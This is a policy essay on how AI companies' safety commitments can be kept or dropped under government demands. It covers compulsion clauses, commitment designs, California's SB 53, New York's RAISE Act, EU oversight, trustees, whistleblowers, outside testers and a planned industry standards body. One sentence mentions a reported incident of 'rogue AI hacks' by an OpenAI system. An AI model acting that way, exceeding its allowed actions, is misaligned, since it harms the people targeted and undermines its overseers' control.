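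A clause that lets a company yield only to orders gives officials a reason to issue them. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a valid order under the Defense Production Act would have satisfied such a clause, but the supply chain designation did not. Orders may last longer than informal concessions, and they may apply to the whole industry. If each order does twice as much damage as an informal concession, the clause helps only if it prevents more than two concessions for each order it prompts.

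To reduce this risk, the company should write the clause to permit departing from its commitment under a binding order, without promising to obey the order. The company could then still withdraw the product, just as the EU clauses require the hospital to stop sending data, or keep fighting the order in court.

### Strict, conditional and report-only commitments

Some people will object that a company should not bind itself this tightly, because it will abandon a strict commitment altogether once keeping it becomes too burdensome. Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company removed in a general rewrite, is an example. Companies can choose among three designs, each of which fails in a different way.

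| Design | What happens when a demand makes it costly | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: the company will always do X | It must bear the cost, break its word or rewrite the policy | Anthropic's original promise to pause | The rewrite may remove more than the demand required |
| Conditional: it will do X unless stated conditions hold | It may depart as far as the conditions allow | OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals | The company usually judges the conditions itself |
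| Report-only: it will say what it does and announce changes | It may change course if it reports this | The safeguards described in Anthropic's Risk Reports | There is little to break, so disclosure is the only restraint |

Anthropic's policy explicitly uses a report-only design. Anthropic will keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes or "track and report" noteworthy deviations, and it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly raise the risk. A company with such a policy has less need to use outside demands as cover, because it breaks no promise when it drops a safeguard, but its critics also have fewer commitments to hold it to.

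The objection is strongest against a commitment with no exceptions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten safeguards and each year has a 20% chance of receiving a binding order against one of them. The company cannot obey the order and keep its policy, so it rewrites the policy. Half the time it removes only that safeguard, and half the time it removes all ten. Its expected loss is 0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10), or 1.1 safeguards a year. With a compulsion clause that it uses honestly, it loses only the safeguard the order targets, so the expected loss is 0.2 a year.

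The clause is then worth having unless the company misuses it to drop more than 0.9 extra safeguards a year. If rewrites removed everything only one time in ten, the strict policy would lose 0.38 safeguards a year, and the clause would be worse once misuse removed more than 0.18 extra a year. The case for an exception thus depends on how often companies use a rewrite to remove more than they need to, and on how easily they can abuse the exception.

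Anthropic rewrote its old policy without using the exception for careless rivals, so a narrow exception does not reliably protect a commitment that a company's leaders no longer believe in. A compulsion clause would not have protected the pause commitment either, because no binding demand required the rewrite.

When outside pressure makes a safety commitment burdensome but doesn't compel the company to break it, the company could borrow from the ICC's hardship clause. It would stay bound by the commitment while it proposed a change to a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the change would have to be the smallest one that would solve the problem. The company would also have to show that it could not have been expected to allow for the burden when it made the commitment. Competition would rarely pass that test because it was foreseeable.

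The company can also amend the compulsion clause. If it can do so overnight, it can delete the word "written" on the day an official calls. To guard against this, the company could promise that any weakening of the clause will take effect only six months after it publishes the new text and will not apply to demands it has already received.

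## Who can hold a company to its commitment

A compulsion clause is only a promise by a company's managers, who could ignore it when it becomes inconvenient. Someone else has to be able to find out and respond. Authorities in the United States and Europe, trustees, employees, customers and outside testers all have some of that power, but the government that made the demand can often obstruct them.

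### State laws that make a framework binding

California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to follow their own frameworks, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk.

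Together, these rules could catch a company that uses an outside demand as cover. Suppose it stops all outside testing and writes in its justification that a federal order required this, but the order covered only one test. The justification arguably misleads the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company could answer that its lawyers read the order broadly. But the law excuses a misleading statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable, so this defence would be weak if the company never asked the agency what the order meant.

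The penalty is small. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, which is half a percent of a $200 million contract. The internal documents revealed in a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine. Developers may redact what they publish to protect national security or obey another law, but they must keep the redacted material for five years, so the Attorney General could still check a company's excuse years later.

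The law covers only the risk of very large disasters, so it doesn't apply to a promise about surveillance. A company that keeps one framework for regulators and another for its voluntary promises can also argue that it only has to follow the first. A promise to pause training that appears only in the voluntary document might then be unprotected, although the ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company said about it. The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that this duty did not cover the OpenAI hacking incident, which state senator Scott Wiener considered a mistake.

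California's Attorney General is not known to have sued anyone under the law in its first eleven months. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. They think California still needs to strengthen those checks.

The duty to publish a justification has not visibly made revisions clearer. Zhu found that, by the strict standard, companies failed to identify 60% of material changes in three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% in five made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect. But a company can explain in its justification why it changed its framework without listing what it changed, and people cannot ask whether a demand explains a change they have not heard of. Zhu therefore proposes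 requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and its amendments in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the amendments lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also creates an oversight office that large developers pay for.

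| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Already, for companies that signed the code of practice |
| Duty when a framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog saying how and why it changed |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act |
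| Who enforces it | The Attorney General | The Attorney General | The European Commission, through its AI Office |

The RAISE Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster. A company could therefore blame an agency whose demand contributed to the harm, but the act would still prohibit it from misdescribing how it had managed the risk.

Congress could pre-empt both statutes, and others like them, by passing a federal law that overrides them. Senate Bill 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the National Law Review noted. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one. States have kept legislating, and by October 2026 Illinois had a similar law, according to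 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California may soon go further. On December 7, 2026, legislators introduced several AI bills, including AB 1, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed in *RTFB* as bringing Senate Bill 53 closer to what it should have been. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that lawmakers want independent auditors stationed at the leading developers. Such auditors might see a government's demand before the company decides how to explain it publicly.

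### European officials and deception law

The EU's AI Office receives both the new framework and the company's account of the changes, so it can compare them without an investigation. Zhu pointed out that the office already has what it needs to calculate how much each company leaves out. The code is voluntary, though. A company that withdraws from it must still obey the AI Act, but can try to show that it complies another way. The Commission is not known to have fined a company for how it explained a change to its framework.

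American consumer-protection law covers some promises that the AI statutes do not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose claims, including voluntary promises, are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. As a rule, though, it can fine a company for deception only if the company is already under an FTC order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had broken a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

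An AI company can still change a promise going forward, as long as it announces the change. Deception law becomes relevant if the company keeps advertising a safeguard it has removed, or perhaps if it lies about why it removed the safeguard. The FTC would have to show that the false claim mattered to customers. That is easier for a promise about users' data than for a promise to pause training, which few people consider when they choose a chatbot. There is no known FTC case about an AI company's safety framework.

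### Trustees, directors and staff

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they have less to gain when the company drops an expensive safeguard. According to Anthropic, they gained the right to regular briefings and powers over outside reviews in April 2026. A trustee who doubted that a government had forced a change could ask for an outside review of the Risk Report that described it. The reviewer might still never see any letter the government sent, because the trust's new power is to seek a review of the report.

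The trust has no veto over changes to the safety framework. The board must consult it, but if the board ignores its advice, the trustees' main remedy is to replace directors, a drastic response to losing one safeguard. According to Fortune's report on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors whom the trust elects. Public shareholders who wanted to defend a commitment would therefore have almost no say. The trust's power has no end date, but the rules allow it to be amended.

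The trust was also in place when the board unanimously dropped the promise to pause. The trustees either agreed with that decision or did not stop it, so having independent trustees does not guarantee that a company will keep its best-known commitment.

OpenAI answers partly to two state officials. It began as a nonprofit, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can intervene to protect a nonprofit's purpose. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose its restructuring into a more conventional company after it accepted several conditions. Delaware's statement of no objection lists three that matter here:

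- On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

These conditions let OpenAI rewrite its Preparedness Framework but restrict the reasons its directors can give for doing so. If the directors removed a safeguard because a customer threatened to leave, the lost revenue alone would not be an acceptable reason. They could argue that the mission needs the money, but they would have to make that argument to a committee that can overrule them. The committee's chair is not allowed to sit on the for-profit company's board, which gives the chair some distance from its business.

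Employees are the people most likely to know that an excuse is false, since some of them will have read the demand. Senate Bill 53 protects staff who report a violation of the law to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee proves that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

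These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. A government-relations manager who negotiated with the Pentagon might know more about a demand than any safety researcher and still not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations, but they would not get the act's new internal channel. Anthropic's policy helps a little, because an expanded version published in March 2026 lets employees ask informally about a possible breach of the company's safety framework before they make an accusation.

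### Customers, testers and an industry body

A customer can turn a published promise into an enforceable one by writing it into a contract. Suppose a hospital's contract requires an AI company to keep outside testing, to give 90 days' notice before weakening it, and to refund the year's fees if the testing stops. If the company breaks those terms, the hospital can sue without waiting for an attorney general, and a few dozen such customers could cost the company far more than California's $1 million penalty. Probably only large customers could do this, because few small ones can negotiate their own terms. A customer may also give up the safeguard in exchange for a discount, even though other people would bear much of the risk.

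Outside testers may soon see much more than customers do. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators with this access might find that a company drafted a change to its safety commitments before it received the demand it blames for the change. That depends on whether they can see legal advice and letters from governments, which a company will want to keep private.

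Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to take in outside evaluators. If it became law, a developer covered by it could no longer end the evaluators' access whenever it chose.

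Volunteers monitor the policy documents. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a tracker called AI Policy Watchtower that records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. Such records matter because companies don't always keep the old text available. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the web address or version label, two of them with material changes. Anthropic had also withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework, so readers can't check its changelog against them. A tracker can't detect outside demands or penalize companies, but it can establish what changed and when, and a government would struggle to prevent that.

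Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that they were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that the body would turn companies' earlier voluntary commitments into specific standards and set qualifications for auditors. The three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

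*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the planned authority is modeled on FINRA, the body that American brokers run to police themselves. But FINRA works under a federal regulator, and most brokers have to belong to it. An AI company could leave a voluntary body when it disliked a ruling and blame antitrust risk, much as BlackRock cited legal inquiries when it left its climate alliance. Not every leading company wants to join. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

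The body could still make excuses harder to use. If its members adopted a common compulsion clause, a company that claimed a government had forced it to drop a safeguard would have to explain why its competitors had kept theirs. But if the members agreed on a weak standard, companies could use it as an excuse, as they can with a legal minimum.

### What outsiders have managed to measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first detailed check on AI companies' promises to a government. It covered the eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024, and divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point for each indicator that it met according to its own published material up to the end of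 2024.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, since they had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments. A zero therefore means only that outsiders could not confirm that the company had kept its promise.

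The companies had said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. They could use that wording as an excuse to stop once a law covers some of those issues, even if the law requires less. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged in July 2026 whether companies had kept their promises to pause, and Zhu measured how openly companies revise their frameworks. Neither of these later studies repeated the scoring of the White House commitments, so we can't tell whether companies now keep more or fewer of them. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from court sentencing tools to international inspections, and considered voluntary commitments by leading developers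 the weakest in design. This is one analyst's judgement, but it fits the evidence that outsiders often cannot verify such commitments.

### When the enforcer also made the demand

An authority is unlikely to punish a company for doing what its own government asked. The president appoints the FTC's commissioners, so they would be reluctant to bring a case against a company that exaggerated a Pentagon demand, particularly if the Pentagon liked the result. The White House agreement of September 2026 has the same problem, because the Pentagon's Emil Michael helps lead its task force.

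Even an independent enforcer may find that the federal government can block it.

| Enforcer | How the federal government could get in its way |
|---|---|
| State attorneys general | Congress could pre-empt the state's law |
| The EU's AI Office | An export-control order could stop the company from sending it information |
| Trustees and directors | Officials could classify the demand, so that only people with clearance could read it |
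| Employees | Secrecy laws could stop them from revealing a classified demand |
| Customers | A binding order could excuse the company from its contract |
| Outside testers | Officials could restrict who may use a model, as they did with Mythos 5 |

California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, which is a serious weakness when the contract is military. Suppose a company's framework promises outside testing of every model, and the company then signs a Pentagon contract that forbids such testing for the version it supplies. California can no longer make the company keep its promise for that version, even though nobody forced the company to sign. The company can truthfully say that the law did not require the testing, and many people will take that to mean it had no choice. Under the model clause, by contrast,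 the contract would not excuse the company from keeping its promise.

The word "strictly" limits what the contract can excuse. The contract in this example has no terms about publication, so the company would still have to publish the change to its framework and an honest justification. It would also have to keep testing the models it sells to everyone else. New York's RAISE Act has no matching release for federal contracts, although, like California's law, it excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

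Courts are the best check when the government that enforces a commitment is also the one demanding that it be weakened, but they can act only if someone sues. Anthropic sued because it opposed the Pentagon's demand. A company that welcomed a demand would not sue, and members of the public usually can't do so in its place, since only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's law and the RAISE Act gives private people no right to sue. A commitment is therefore safer if at least one of its enforcers belongs to a different government from the one making demands. For example, a state attorney general has less reason to overlook a broken commitment when the pressure comes from the Pentagon, and the FTC or New York would be better placed to enforce one if the pressure came from California.

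### Several enforcers, and orders that conflict

Several enforcers are also more likely than one to expose a false excuse. If three investigate independently and each has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In the earlier model, using cover benefits the company only if the chance of exposure is below 43%, so one enforcer would not deter it but three would. The advantage disappears if all three rely on the same published justification, because they will then tend to miss the same things.

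When several regulators each set a minimum, their rules rarely conflict, because a company can follow the strictest one. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that reports to both states within 72 hours complies with each law. Companies often object that several regulators will give them conflicting orders, but reporting to both states only adds paperwork and gives a company no reason to drop a safeguard.

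A real conflict arises when one government forbids what another requires. For example, the United States might prohibit a company from showing certain test results to foreign officials while the EU's AI Office demands them. If the company can't get an exemption from either government, it has to break one of the rules or withdraw the model from Europe. It could then truthfully blame the conflict for withholding those results, but not for withholding the rest of its report or cancelling the tests. It should publish both provisions, as far as the law allows. Otherwise, a company that already wanted to share less could obey the more convenient government and claim it had no choice.
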